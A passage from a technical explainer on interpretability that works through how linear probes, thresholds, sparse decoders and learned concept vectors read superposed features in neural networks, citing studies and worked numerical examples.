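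One can also extend Vompa's calculation to every input and see where the second factor of k comes from. This requires adding up the failure probabilities over every target, every set of k other concepts and every pattern of positive and negative values. The logarithm in the formula then becomes

ln m + ln(number of sets) + k ln 2 + ln(1/δ)

In the example, the logarithm of the number of sets is about 188 and the whole expression is about 218, compared with 16.8 for a single set, so the required width rises to about 35,000 dimensions. For large m, the logarithm of the number of sets is roughly k ln(m/k), and the formula has a factor of k in front, so the width is again of order k² log m. The 35,000 dimensions are less than half of the 88,000 because this calculation limits the sum of the cosines directly, without requiring each cosine to be small.

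| What the width guarantees | Directions | Sufficient width in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Every input, by limiting each cosine | Random | 88,000 |
| Every input, by limiting each sum of cosines | Random | 35,000 |
| Every input | Designed, using polynomials | 6,889 |
| One active set fixed in advance, with 99% probability | Random | 2,700 |

Most of the gap between 88,000 and 2,700 therefore comes from using random directions to protect against every possible set, and designing the directions well closes much of it.

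The more relevant guarantee depends on who chooses the inputs. The smaller width is reasonable for ordinary text if which concepts are active does not depend on the accidental overlaps between directions. A safety monitor may face users who search for inputs that mislead it, in which case the worst-case guarantee is more relevant. Even then, the worst-case bound may be pessimistic, because a user has to write text that activates a misleading combination of concepts and little else.

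### Trained directions and unusual combinations

The necessary width from Garg and colleagues applies to trained networks that fit the additive model, because it covers every possible arrangement of concept directions. The sufficient widths do not necessarily apply to trained networks, because they are based on good directions existing or random ones usually working, and training may produce neither. Vompa calls the connection to language models speculative, and Li and colleagues leave open whether learned directions are reliable.

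The smaller guarantee can fail if the directions tend to point even slightly toward a shared direction. Suppose every pair of directions has a cosine of 0.025, an angle of 88.6 degrees. Twenty active concepts, each with a value of 1, then add exactly 0.5 to the reading of an absent concept, whatever the width of the layer. Subtracting a constant would correct this shift only if the number of active concepts were the same in every text.

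The guarantee also assumes that the active set is independent of the directions, but in a trained network the same texts influence both. Vompa gives the example of "Christmas" and "December", which often occur together and can have similar directions. The overlap helps on ordinary texts, where each concept raises the reading of the other, but hurts on unusual combinations such as "Christmas in July". If the two directions had a cosine of 0.6, Christmas alone would make the December probe read 0.6, which is outside the tolerance. A guarantee for every input would cover this combination only if the network's directions met the guarantee's conditions.

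With good estimates of the concept directions, one can calculate the worst-case error without assuming that the directions are random. With k concepts active, the largest possible error for an absent concept is the sum of its probe's k largest absolute responses to other concepts. For an active concept, the error is at most the error in the probe's response to its own direction plus the sum of its k − 1 largest absolute responses to other concepts. This check covers only concepts whose directions have been estimated.

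### The number of active concepts is unknown

Both formulas need k, which nobody knows for a real language model. Sparse autoencoders do not provide a reliable estimate, because researchers often set the number of active features before training. Vompa, for instance, fixed it at 32 for autoencoders trained on the language model Qwen3-4B. The value of k also depends on how finely one divides concepts. A text about a poodle might activate one concept, or separate concepts for dogs, pets and curly hair.

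An error in k matters more for the guarantee that covers every input. If the true k in the example were 40 instead of 20, the width for that guarantee would rise from 88,000 to about 354,000, while the other width would rise from 2,700 to about 5,400.

The number of active concepts is also a crude measure when their strengths differ. Vompa's proof shows that, for a fixed set of active concepts, the spread of the leakage depends on the sum of their squared values, which is at most k when no value exceeds 1. The worst-case leakage depends on the sum of their absolute values.

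Many weakly active concepts can cause more leakage than a few strong ones. Suppose 5 concepts have a value of 1 and 1,500 have a value of 0.1. The squares add up to 20, so the typical leakage is the same as from 20 concepts with a value of 1. The absolute values add up to 155, so the worst-case bound is nearly eight times as large as it is for those 20. Counting only the five strong concepts would underestimate the variance of the leakage by a factor of four.

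## When to add a threshold or a sparse decoder

A linear reading includes all the leakage from other concepts, so the thousands of concepts absent from an input can get small nonzero readings. A threshold can remove these. A hard threshold keeps the reading b_i·h if it exceeds a cut-off t and otherwise returns zero. Neural networks more often subtract t from the reading and then apply a rectifier, but the subtraction also lowers the readings of present concepts by t.

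Adding a threshold can greatly improve average accuracy. For example, if 100,000 concepts have random directions in 4,096 dimensions and 20 of them are active at a value of 1, even the best linear readings account for only about 4 percent of the concepts' variance, as calculated earlier, because small leakage into the many absent concepts adds up. A hard threshold at 0.3 removes the leakage from all but about one absent concept per input, which raises the share of variance accounted for to about 99 percent.

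This cut-off also makes the probe miss weak concepts, including half of those with value 0.3 and about 93 percent of those with value 0.2. Lowering the cut-off to 0.2 would catch half of the concepts with value 0.2, but it would also let through about 210 absent concepts per input. At the lower cut-off, a monitor for a single concept present on one input in 5,000 would raise about ten false alarms for every real occurrence.

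### Two concepts on one axis

A threshold can also recover concepts that no linear probe reads well. In the earlier example from Shi and colleagues, where h = z_1 − z_2, let each concept be present with probability p. Each concept has variance p(1 − p), so h has variance 2p(1 − p), and the covariance of z_1 with h is p(1 − p). The squared correlation is

[p(1 − p)]² / (p(1 − p) × 2p(1 − p)) = 1/2

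The best linear reader is h/2 + p. The probability p cancels out of the slope, so rarity does not help a linear reader. For rare concepts, it outputs about 1/2 when concept 1 is present and about −1/2 when concept 2 is present.

A rectified reader takes the positive part of h as concept 1 and the positive part of −h as concept 2. It makes a mistake only when both are present, which happens with probability p². The share of variance it explains is therefore 1 − p²/(p(1 − p)), or 1 − p/(1 − p):

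| Probability of each concept | Best linear reader | Rectified reader |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.89 |
| 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.99 |

When both concepts are present, h is zero, as it is when both are absent, so no decoder can distinguish the two cases. If the concepts can differ in strength, a value of 5 for the first and 3 for the second gives the same h as a value of 2 for the first alone.

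Three directions at 120 degrees to each other behave similarly. When one concept is active, the rectified readings are exact, because the leakage into the other two is negative and rectification sets it to zero. When two equally strong concepts are active, the reading for each is half its true value.

### The toy models behind this account

This explanation of superposition comes from Elhage and colleagues' experiments with small networks. Each network compressed a list of concept values into a shorter activation vector and tried to recover the list from matched readings. Each concept value was zero with a fixed probability and otherwise uniform between 0 and 1. Training adjusted the directions and the bias, a constant added to each reading, to minimise the squared error weighted by each concept's importance.

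The networks stored more concepts than they had dimensions, with overlap, only if the concepts were rare and the output had a rectifier. Without a rectifier, they stored only as many concepts as they had dimensions, however rare the concepts were.

The rectifier sets negative outputs to zero, so when only one concept is active, negative leakage into the others causes no error. A small negative bias also removes small positive leakage by pushing it below zero. The network can lengthen its feature directions to compensate for the bias, but only at one concept strength. With a bias of −0.1 and a squared length of 1.1, a concept of value 1 still produces an output of 1, but a value of 0.2 produces 0.12 and anything below 0.09 produces 0.

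The best arrangement changes abruptly as concepts become rarer. With two concepts and one dimension, the network either gives the dimension to one concept or places the two in opposite directions, and it switches to opposite directions when that gives the lower error. Networks with 400 concepts and 30 dimensions tended to arrange concepts in opposite pairs over a wide range of sparsity. Some networks formed triangles, pentagons and tetrahedra, though Elhage and colleagues suspected that these tidy shapes were partly specific to their toy model.

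Later results for larger networks are mostly different. In *Emergent phases of superposition*, Guo, Liu and Gore (2026) trained the rectified model on 10,000 equally important concepts, with an average of 50 active at a time. Narrow networks stored some concepts and dropped the rest almost entirely, even though nothing distinguished one concept from another. Wider networks stored more, and those above a critical width stored all of them. The critical width grows in proportion to k log(m/k), where k is now the average number of active concepts.

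Far below the critical width, the average error is close to that of always answering zero. Far above it, the mean squared error per concept is approximately

2σ²k² ln(m/k) / (dm)

where σ² is the variance in the strength of a concept when it is present. This variance appears because of the bias. The bias has to be about √(2 ln(m/k)) times the typical leakage to silence most of the absent concepts. Lengthening the directions compensates for concepts of roughly average strength, but strong ones then read too high and weak ones too low.

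Guo and colleagues also varied how often each concept occurred. The networks stored frequent concepts first, and uneven frequencies raised the critical width but lowered the overall error. Correlations between concepts also matter. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, correlated concepts formed circular arrangements, which changed to opposite pairs when rectified networks had more dimensions.

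### Thresholds and the worst case

A threshold reduces the necessary width much less when the guarantee must cover every input. Garg and colleagues prove this for concepts that are either absent or present with a value of 1. Each probe has its own cut-off t_i, and b_i·h must exceed it exactly when concept i is present, on every input with at most k active concepts. The reading only has to be on the correct side of the cut-off, rather than close to the concept value. For k below √m, the necessary width is still of the same order as for linear readings, so it grows almost as fast as the square of k.

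The proof reuses the argument for linear readings. We can rescale each probe so that it reads 1 when its own concept appears alone. Its cut-off must then be below 1 and at least 0, the reading for an empty input. If the layer is too narrow, some probe has readings above 1/(k − 1) in absolute value for 2k other concepts, and at least k of these readings have the same sign.

- If they are positive, k of those concepts together produce a reading above 1 without the target, which is a false alarm.
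- If they are negative, k − 1 of them outweigh the target's own response and push the reading below 0, so the probe misses the target.

No cut-off avoids the error in either case. (Garg and colleagues set the bar at 1/k and spell out only the false alarm. The slightly higher bar covers the missed target as well, and does not change the order of the result.)

Adding a bias and an increasing activation function doesn't help either, because it leaves the order of the readings unchanged. If the output is positive exactly when the concept is present, some cut-off on b_i·h also separates inputs with the concept from those without it. Garg and colleagues leave open how much a two-layer decoder could gain.

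This result is compatible with the jump from 4 to 99 percent in the earlier example. Average accuracy weights each input by how often it occurs, and most of the linear error in that example is small leakage into absent concepts. The worst-case guarantee depends on rare combinations of concepts that all push one probe the same way. These combinations can raise the reading for an absent target above the reading the target would produce alone, so a threshold high enough to remove the leakage would also remove the target when it appears alone.

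### Many decisions from one activation vector

A network or a monitor usually makes many threshold decisions from the same activation vector, and their errors are related. Li and colleagues analyse a layer where concepts have random directions and k concepts are present, each with a value of 1. For every pair of concepts, a probe a_i + a_j tests whether both are present. Without leakage, its output is 0, 1 or 2, so the obvious cut-off is 1.5.

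They compare two standards of success: that the expected number of wrong decisions approaches zero, and that the probability of having no wrong decisions approaches one. These standards require different widths. When log k is much smaller than log m, the sharp limits are:

| Standard | Cut-off of 1.5 | Best cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of errors approaches zero | 16k ln m | 4k ln m |
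| Probability of no errors approaches one | 8k ln m | 2k ln m |

The expected number of errors is the stricter standard because errors come in clusters. Suppose leakage gives an absent concept a readout of 0.6. Adding the readout of a present concept, which is about 1, gives 1.6. The same error can then occur in nearly every pair of this absent concept and one of the k present ones. Rare draws with many such errors raise the average even though most draws have none.

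Li and colleagues give an extreme example in which 1,024 concepts are active out of 1,024⁶⁴, far more than any network could store. At 1.5 times the width at which the cut-off of 1.5 starts to succeed, every decision was correct in all 4,096 simulated draws, yet the expected number of errors was about 2.8 × 10¹⁹. The average number of errors can therefore be a poor guide to how often all the decisions are correct.

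The choice of cut-off matters a great deal when the number of dimensions is near the theoretical minimum. Far more concepts are absent than present, so the largest leakage is larger among the absent ones, and the best cut-off is above the midpoint. With 1,024 active concepts out of about 10¹², and 35 percent more dimensions than the minimum, a cut-off adjusted this way gave entirely correct decisions in 3,984 of 4,096 draws, compared with two draws for the cut-off of 1.5.

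For detecting single concepts, the limiting width with the best cut-off is

k(√(2 ln k) + √(2 ln(m − k)))²

With 20 active concepts out of 100,000, this comes to about 1,050 dimensions, compared with 1,840 for a cut-off of one half. The best cut-off at 1,050 dimensions is about 0.66. These limits are exact only for very large numbers, and they assume random directions and equally strong concepts. In a trained network, the cut-off should therefore come from data.

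To detect two concepts together, it is better to apply a threshold to each reading and then combine the yes-or-no answers than to test the sum of the two readings. When m = k⁴, separate thresholds require a width of 18k ln k. Testing the sum requires 50k ln k, because an unusually high reading of one concept can make up for the absence of the other.

### Sparse decoders

A threshold is applied to each reading separately, whereas a sparse decoder searches for a small set of concepts that together account for the whole activation vector. The decoder can work even when no threshold does.

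The earlier text is heavily political, with a value of 10, and faintly sarcastic, with a value of 0.2. The sarcasm direction is 85 degrees from the politics direction. If we add an economics direction at 83 degrees from politics and at right angles to sarcasm, and the text isn't about economics, the matched readings are 10.02 for politics, 1.07 for sarcasm and 1.22 for economics. Any cut-off that keeps sarcasm also keeps economics, which is absent.

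Iterative hard thresholding corrects such errors by checking its first guess against the activation vector:

1. Take all the matched readings, keep the k largest in absolute value and set the others to zero.
2. Multiply each feature direction by its current estimate, add up the results and subtract the sum from the activation vector.
3. Take matched readings of the remainder and add them to the estimates.
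4. Keep the k largest estimates again and return to step 2.

With k = 2, the estimates for the political text develop as follows:

| | Politics | Sarcasm | Economics |
|---|---|---|---|
| True value | 10 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Matched readings | 10.02 | 1.07 | 1.22 |
| First estimate | 10.02 | 0 | 1.22 |
| Second estimate | 9.87 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Third estimate | 10.00 | 0.21 | 0 |

The first estimate picks the wrong concept. But once the method has subtracted most of the politics vector, sarcasm helps explain the remainder and economics does not.

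Matching pursuit finds the direction with the largest reading, subtracts that concept's contribution and repeats the search on the remainder. Here it removes politics first, leaving readings of 0.20 for sarcasm and almost zero for economics. A variant called orthogonal matching pursuit refits the values of all the chosen concepts by least squares after each step, which gives exactly 10 for politics and 0.2 for sarcasm.

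Of all the lists of concept values that reproduce the activation vector exactly, basis pursuit picks the one with the smallest sum of absolute values. Suppose three concepts have the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.8, 0.6), and the activation vector is (0.8, 0.6). Basis pursuit picks the third concept alone, because it reproduces the vector with a sum of 1, while the first two together require values of 0.8 and 0.6, a sum of 1.4. This answer would be wrong if the first two concepts were the active ones, so the method needs enough dimensions that only one sparse list of values reproduces the vector. For noisy activations, a related method called the LASSO allows a small mismatch with the activation vector and balances it against the sum of absolute values.

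The number of dimensions needed grows much more slowly for a sparse decoder than for a linear reading. Garg and colleagues cite a classical result from compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse signals from few measurements. With suitable directions and a width of order k log(m/k), basis pursuit exactly recovers every noiseless input in which at most k of m concepts are active. Li and colleagues cite a limit of about 2k ln(m/k) for typical inputs with nonnegative values and random directions. For 20 active concepts out of 100,000, that limit is about 340 dimensions, roughly a third of what the best threshold needs.

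Directions are usually considered suitable if they have the restricted isometry property, which means that the squared length of any weighted sum of 2k of them is close to the sum of the squared weights. Two different sparse inputs then cannot produce nearly the same activation vector. Vompa notes that recovery also remains stable under noise if the squared length and the sum of squared weights differ by less than about 41 percent. Random directions have this property with high probability, but it is hard to check for a trained network. Shi and colleagues point out that small pairwise cosines can guarantee it only for k up to about the square root of the layer's dimension d, or 64 when d is 4,096.

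A sparse decoder also requires accurate concept directions, especially for strong concepts. If the estimated politics direction is off by one degree, subtracting politics leaves an error of length 10 × sin 1°, or about 0.17, which is nearly as large as the sarcasm signal the decoder is meant to detect. A concept missing from the decoder's list causes a similar problem, because the decoder fits that concept's contribution using the concepts on the list.

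A threshold is therefore the better starting point for someone with labelled examples of a single concept, because it doesn't require the directions of other concepts and adds almost no computation. A sparse decoder makes more sense for reading many concepts at once, or when strong concepts with well-estimated directions make a weak one hard to detect.

### Sparse decoding inside an autoencoder

Sparse autoencoders estimate the directions and the concept values together, but the usual encoders compute the values in a single step. A TopK autoencoder, for example, takes one set of readings and keeps the k largest. Vompa argues that such encoders have the same limits as linear readers, citing Garg and colleagues' result on activation functions. That result assumes a fixed cut-off for each concept, so it covers rectified encoders directly, but not TopK encoders, whose cut-off varies with the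 input.

Vompa's IHT-SAE begins with a TopK encoder and adds rounds of iterative hard thresholding. Each round uses the decoder's directions to compute the part of the activation not yet reconstructed, and training sets the size of the corrections. Vompa compared it with a plain TopK autoencoder and MP-SAE, an earlier design whose encoder runs matching pursuit. All three kept at most 32 features active and had four times as many features as the layer had dimensions.

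The tests used activations from CLIP, an image model, and from the language model Qwen3-4B. Vompa measured how much of the activations' variance each autoencoder reproduced, and how much the model's loss rose when its reconstruction replaced the original activations:

| Encoder | CLIP: variance explained | CLIP: rise in loss | Qwen3-4B: rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.700 | 0.056 | 0.100 |
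| IHT-SAE, 4 rounds | 0.751 | 0.029 | 0.098 |
| IHT-SAE, 8 rounds | 0.758 | 0.023 | 0.125 |
| IHT-SAE, 16 rounds | 0.758 | 0.026 | 0.132 |
| MP-SAE, 32 steps | 0.762 | 0.020 | 0.041 |

On the image model, four rounds of refinement halved the damage to the loss, and further rounds added little. On the language model, four rounds made almost no difference and more rounds increased the damage, while matching pursuit reduced it by more than half. Sixteen rounds of IHT-SAE take about as much computation as the 32 steps of MP-SAE, so computation does not explain the gap.

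Vompa attributes the difference to how the feature values are distributed. In the language model, a few values are far larger than the rest, and matching pursuit removes these before they can distort the smaller ones. In the image model, the values are more even. This explanation is plausible, but it is based on one layer of each model. On Qwen3-4B, the explained variance was about 0.999 for every encoder, even though the loss differed greatly between them. Neither explained variance nor loss tests whether the autoencoder found the concepts that the network itself represents.

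Vompa also suggests that language models could use iterative decoding internally, since transformers can carry out such algorithms over several layers. The models could then store concepts more densely than a linear probe can read. There is no direct evidence yet that they do this.

### The network's own weights as readers

A network's later layers have the same problem as an outside probe, because their weights also read concepts through inner products. If one component writes the vector a_j into the activations and another reads them with b_i, their direct connection has strength b_i·a_j, which researchers at Anthropic call a virtual weight. This is the same quantity as a probe's response to another concept, and the matrix of virtual weights has the same limited rank. Some components will therefore have connections that serve no purpose, which the researchers call interference weights.

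Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) studied interference weights in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* by reinterpreting the earlier toy models. One network had to pass 100 features through 20 dimensions and return each unchanged, so the only useful connections were those from a feature to itself. They then trained a second network from a different random start. The useful connections were strong in both networks, but the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other.

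In that network, the two kinds of weights could largely be separated by size. In a harder task, where 128 features passed through 16 dimensions and also had to influence one another, useful and interference weights had similar sizes. Olah and colleagues therefore consider a second definition, based on how much removing a weight changes the loss. They found that scores that take less compute, such as a weight's average effect on its target, could retain much of the useful effect, but they call the whole note preliminary and their confidence low.

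In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) found interference weights in a trained transformer. The model has one layer, 256 dimensions and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens (words and word fragments). Its 2.9 million parameters expand to about 331 million virtual weights between tokens, positions, learned features and outputs.

In the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", for example, the model has to predict "E" after "IN". The strongest direct connection from "IN" favours "utions", a token that never follows "IN" in the training data. This connection can only make predictions worse, but it has little effect because other paths strongly favour different tokens. Competition among the possible outputs suppresses the leakage here, much as a threshold would.

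Turner and colleagues score each virtual weight by its effectiveness, an estimate of how much it changes the model's predictions, and by its helpfulness, the rise in loss when they remove it. Removing the least effective 70 percent of the weights raised the loss by only about 0.01 nats (units based on natural logarithms) from roughly 3.3, and removing 85 percent raised it by about 0.07. Removing the same percentages of the smallest weights instead raised the loss much more, so a weight's size is a poor guide to whether the network relies on it.

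The most effective weights were overwhelmingly helpful, but moderately effective weights were a mix of helpful and harmful. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6 percent had positive average helpfulness. Turner and colleagues estimate that about 2.4 percent of all the weights provide 90 percent of the total benefit, so most of the helpful weights matter very little. That 2.4 percent is still about 8 million connections, nearly three times the number of parameters in the original model.

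## Learning the probe from labelled examples

So far the feature directions were known, but in practice people usually learn a probe from labelled examples, some of which contain the concept (the positives) and some of which do not (the negatives). The two groups nearly always differ in other ways too, and the probe picks up those differences. This is a second source of leakage, and it affects even concepts whose directions are at right angles.

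### What the mean difference contains

The simplest learned probe is the mean difference, the average activation of the positives minus the average activation of the negatives. Under the additive model, a group's average activation is the sum of all the feature directions, each multiplied by the average value of its concept in that group. If the noise has the same average in both groups, subtracting gives

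Δ = g_1 a_1 + g_2 a_2 + … + g_m a_m

where the gap g_j is the average value of concept j among the positives minus its average among the negatives.

Suppose a company wants a probe for complaints in customer emails. Half of the training emails are complaints, with a value of 1, and the other half have a value of 0. Eighty percent of the complaints mention a refund, as do 50 percent of the other emails. The network stores complaints and refunds along directions a_1 and a_2, which have length 1 and are at right angles. The mean difference is then a_1 + 0.3a_2. When this is used as the probe, a complaint adds 1 to the reading and a refund adds 0.3. An email that thanks the company for a refund therefore gets a reading of 0.3, even though the two concept directions don't overlap.

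If the directions overlap, the two kinds of leakage combine. The mean difference responds to its own concept with g_1 + g_2 cos θ and to the second concept with g_1 cos θ + g_2. At 80 degrees, with a cosine of 0.174 and the gap of 0.3, the response to refunds is 45 percent of the response to complaints.

Small gaps also add up. If a hundred other concepts are each five percentage points more common among the positives, the probe reads 5 on an input that contains all of them but not the target. This is a realistic risk when the positives come from one kind of document and the negatives from another. Chance also produces gaps. With 100 positives and 100 negatives drawn at random, a concept present in half of all texts has a typical gap of √(1/200), or about 0.07. Collecting more examples shrinks these chance gaps but not those that reflect a real difference between the groups.

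### The Fisher discriminant

The mean difference ignores how much the activations vary within each class. The Fisher discriminant takes this into account:

b = S⁻¹Δ

Here S is the within-class covariance matrix, which describes how activations vary around their class average. This probe is the labelled counterpart of the least-squares probe, with S⁻¹ in place of C⁻¹. An ordinary least-squares fit to labels of 0 and 1 gives the same direction.

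In the email example, the complaint value does not vary within a class, but the refund value does. Its variance is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 among complaints and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 among other emails, which averages 0.205. If the noise has variance σ² in every direction, the activations have a within-class variance of σ² along a_1 and 0.205 + σ² along a_2. The discriminant divides each part of the mean difference by the variance along it:

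b ∝ a_1/σ² + 0.3a_2/(0.205 + σ²)

Rescaling the probe so that it responds to its own concept with 1 gives

response to refunds = 0.3σ²/(0.205 + σ²)

With a noise variance of 0.05, the response is about 0.06, a fifth of the mean difference's leakage. The response shrinks to zero as the noise goes to zero and approaches 0.3 when the noise is very large.

### Useful evidence and measurement error

The discriminant keeps some of the leakage because a mention of a refund is evidence of a complaint. This evidence adds little when the noise is low, because the activation along a_1 is then almost enough to identify a complaint on its own. It should get more weight as the noise increases.

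The error rates below are for a noise variance of 0.05 and a cut-off halfway between the two class averages in the training data. In the last column, the pattern is reversed, so refunds appear in 50 percent of complaints and 80 percent of other emails:

| Probe | Response to refunds | Errors on emails like the training set | Errors when the pattern reverses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint direction a_1 | 0 | 1.27% | 1.27% |
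| Fisher discriminant | 0.06 | 1.21% | 1.47% |
| Mean difference | 0.30 | 2.3% | 4.3% |

The discriminant makes the fewest errors on familiar emails because it also responds slightly to refunds. When the pattern reverses, that response causes it to make more errors than the pure complaint direction. The mean difference makes the most errors in both cases because it gives refunds five times the weight that the evidence warrants.

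For a measurement, any leakage is an error. If a researcher wants to know how strongly the network represents an email as a complaint, the reading for an email that mentions a refund is 0.06 too high, however often refunds and complaints occur together elsewhere. Whether to remove the leakage therefore depends on what the probe is for. A company that sorts a steady stream of similar emails can keep it, while someone who will draw conclusions from individual readings should try to remove it. A safety monitor is also a classifier, but the inputs that matter most to it may look unlike its training data, so it is often closer to the second case.

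### The vector that detects and the pattern that a concept writes

Brain researchers face the same problem when they train classifiers on signals from many electrodes. An electrode with a large weight may be far from the brain activity of interest. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) warn in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* that a surgeon who relied on such weights might cut in the wrong place. They distinguish the extraction filter, which detects a signal, from the activation pattern, which the signal adds to the data. In the terms used so far, the filter is the probe vector b and the pattern is, ideally, the feature direction a.

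*Learning How to Explain Neural Networks* (Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues, 2017) gives a small example. A signal adds (1, 0) to the data and a distractor adds (1, 1), so the dual vector for the signal is (1, −1). The second entry of the data contains none of the signal, but its weight is equal in magnitude to the first entry's. If the distractor's direction changes, the probe has to change too, even though the signal's direction stays the same. Kindermans and colleagues conclude that the distractor largely determines the direction of the weights.

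The same thing happens with random noise. In an example from Haufe and colleagues, two classes have average activations of (1.5, 0) and (−1.5, 0), so only the first channel distinguishes them. But the noise in the two channels is negatively correlated, so adding twice the second channel to the first cancels much of it. The discriminant is therefore proportional to (1, 2), with the larger weight on the channel that contains no signal. Its reading has a correlation of 0.92 with the class label, compared with 0.83 for the first channel alone.

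Haufe and colleagues convert a probe vector into a pattern by multiplying it by the covariance matrix of the data. In their example, the matrix has rows (3.27, −0.30) and (−0.30, 0.15). Multiplying it by the probe vector (1, 2) gives (2.67, 0), which correctly points along the first channel.

For the Fisher discriminant, S⁻¹Δ, the conversion always returns the mean difference Δ, up to scale. The covariance of the data is the within-class covariance S plus a term from the difference between the class means, π(1 − π)ΔΔᵀ, where π is the share of positives. Multiplying S⁻¹Δ by S gives Δ, and multiplying it by the second term gives a multiple of Δ.

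The pattern can therefore differ from the feature direction. In the email example, the pattern is a_1 + 0.3a_2, the average change in activations from other emails to complaints, which includes 0.3a_2 because complaints mention refunds more often. Converting the probe to a pattern removes the probe's tilt away from distractors but restores the full leakage from co-occurrence.

In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) applied this distinction to concept activation vectors, which are concept directions learned from labelled images, usually as the weights of a linear classifier. They proposed using the pattern instead. For a concept that is either present or absent, the pattern is the mean difference. To test this, they obtained true concept directions by changing one thing in an image and recording how the activations changed. They added a timestamp to photographs of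 skin, brightened X-rays of hands, or replaced a part of a computer-generated bird.

In all 13 convolutional layers of the image network VGG16, the mean difference was closer to the true direction than the weights of a support vector machine, a common linear classifier. The classifier weights better separated images with the concept from images without it. Pahde and colleagues also retrained networks to ignore the timestamp by penalising their sensitivity along the learned vector. In VGG16, the share of the network's decision attributed to the timestamp region fell from 0.62 to 0.26 with the mean difference, but only to between 0.54 and 0.60 with four kinds of classifier weights. In two other architectures, no vector lowered this share by more than 0.03.

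The bird images, at least, suited the mean difference, because the generator chose the other parts of each bird at random and so few concepts occurred more often with the target than without it. Pahde and colleagues count the signals of other concepts as distractors, along with the noise. This is reasonable if those concepts are unrelated to the label, but a related concept becomes part of the pattern. Pahde and colleagues also recommend classifier weights for deciding whether a concept is present.

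### Reading a concept and steering with it

The two kinds of vector also differ in how well they steer a model. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared them by defining a whole family of directions between the two:

b_λ ∝ (S + λI)⁻¹Δ

A small λ gives a probe close to the discriminant, and a very large one gives the mean difference. Raising λ has the same effect on the direction as adding noise with variance λ. In the email example, raising λ would steadily increase the leakage from 0.06 to 0.3. Activation scales differ greatly between models, so Sadeghi and Becker express λ as a multiple of τ, the average within-class variance per dimension.

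They tested directions for truthfulness and sentiment in three language models, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. For reading, they scored each direction by its AUROC, the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one. For steering, they added the direction to the activations and measured how much more the model favoured a true answer over the best false one, or positive words over negative ones. Stronger steering also changes unrelated predictions more, so they compared directions at strengths that changed the model's predictions on 200 neutral sentences by the same amount.

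The table shows which values of λ worked best, including any that were within one standard error of the best. The last column gives the steering effect at λ = τ as a share of the effect of the mean difference:

| Concept and model | Best λ for reading | Best λ for steering | Steering effect at λ = τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness, Llama | τ to 3τ | 316τ | 0.21 |
| Truthfulness, Qwen | τ | 100τ to 316τ | 0.25 |
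| Truthfulness, Gemma | 0.3τ to τ | 32τ | 0.64 |
| Sentiment, Llama | 3τ | 32τ | 0.76 |
| Sentiment, Qwen | 3τ | 32τ | 0.79 |
| Sentiment, Gemma | τ | 10τ to 32τ | 1.00 |

The best probes had an AUROC between 0.96 and 0.98, while the mean difference reached only 0.60 to 0.89. In all six cases, the best steering directions were closer to the mean difference than the best probes were.

Sadeghi and Becker repeated the comparison at ten depths in each model, which gave 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. The best steering directions were closer to the mean difference in 59 of them. The exception was truthfulness in an early layer of Llama, where adding the mean difference did not make the model favour true answers. In 55 of the 59, the best ranges for reading and steering did not overlap.

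Most of the result follows from assuming that the model's behaviour responds only to the part of the push that lies along the mean difference. The directions near the discriminant had a cosine of only 0.25 to 0.46 with the mean difference, and the limit on side effects allowed pushing them only 1.3 to 1.5 times as hard as the mean difference. The steering effects predicted from these two quantities correlated with the measured effects at 0.91 or higher in every case. The birth-year probes of Emneby and colleagues also fit this account, since penalising large weights made them less accurate but better for editing the model's answers.

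The best direction for steering is less clear. For sentiment, a direction between the two extremes steered 27 to 56 percent more strongly than the mean difference. But the probe used up to 120 words of each review, while steering used the first 24 words followed by a fixed phrase. When Sadeghi and Becker used the same text for both, the advantage disappeared in Llama and Gemma and fell to 31 percent in Qwen. The best probes and the best steering directions still differed in all six cases.

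The count of 59 out of 60 is also weaker evidence than it seems, because different layers of one model process the same texts and the study covers only two concepts in three models. When there are fewer examples than dimensions, S has no inverse, so the family's limit as λ goes to zero is not the true Fisher discriminant. The truthfulness directions and the test used different questions from the same collection. Testing on neutral sentences measures how much a push disturbs unrelated text, but not whether the push also adds concepts that usually accompany the target.

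The strong steering effect of the mean difference does not rule out leakage from other concepts. Adding a_1 + 0.3a_2 to a model's activations would make its text more like a complaint and also more about refunds, and both changes might raise its complaint score.

### Misleading angles between learned vectors

Because each mean difference contains parts of other concepts, the angle between two of them can differ greatly from the angle between the feature directions. Suppose two concepts have directions a_1 and a_2 at right angles, are each present in half of the texts, and have a correlation of ρ. Their mean differences are a_1 + ρa_2 and a_2 + ρa_1, and the cosine between these is 2ρ/(1 + ρ²). A correlation of 0.3 gives a cosine of 0.55, so the mean differences are 57 degrees apart instead of 90.

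Concepts that exclude each other have the opposite effect. If every image shows one object that is equally likely to be red, blue or green, the mean difference for red is a_red − ½a_blue − ½a_green. If the feature directions are at right angles, the learned vectors for any two colours are 120 degrees apart.

In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) studied such entanglement by training image networks on three versions of an artificial dataset. In the first, every combination of colour, shape and texture was equally likely. In the second, all red shapes were triangles, and in the third, red and triangle always occurred together. The vectors for red and triangle had no positive association in the first version, had a small one in the second, and nearly coincided in the third.

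They also found negative cosines between colours and concluded that the network encodes mutually exclusive concepts in opposing directions. That may be true, but the labels can produce negative cosines even if the network stores the colours at right angles, as the calculation for red, blue and green shows. Each dataset also had its own network, so the experiment does not separate what the network learned from how the examples affected the vector.

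Entangled vectors can lead to false conclusions about what a network uses. One class, "striped triangles", depends only on stripes and shape. But in the second version of the dataset, a standard test of how a class responds to a concept vector indicated that red also made this class more likely. Nicolson and colleagues think the network is unlikely to have relied on colour, because it recognised all 2,374 test images with striped triangles. The vector for red probably scored well because it partly pointed towards triangles.

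### Balancing the examples

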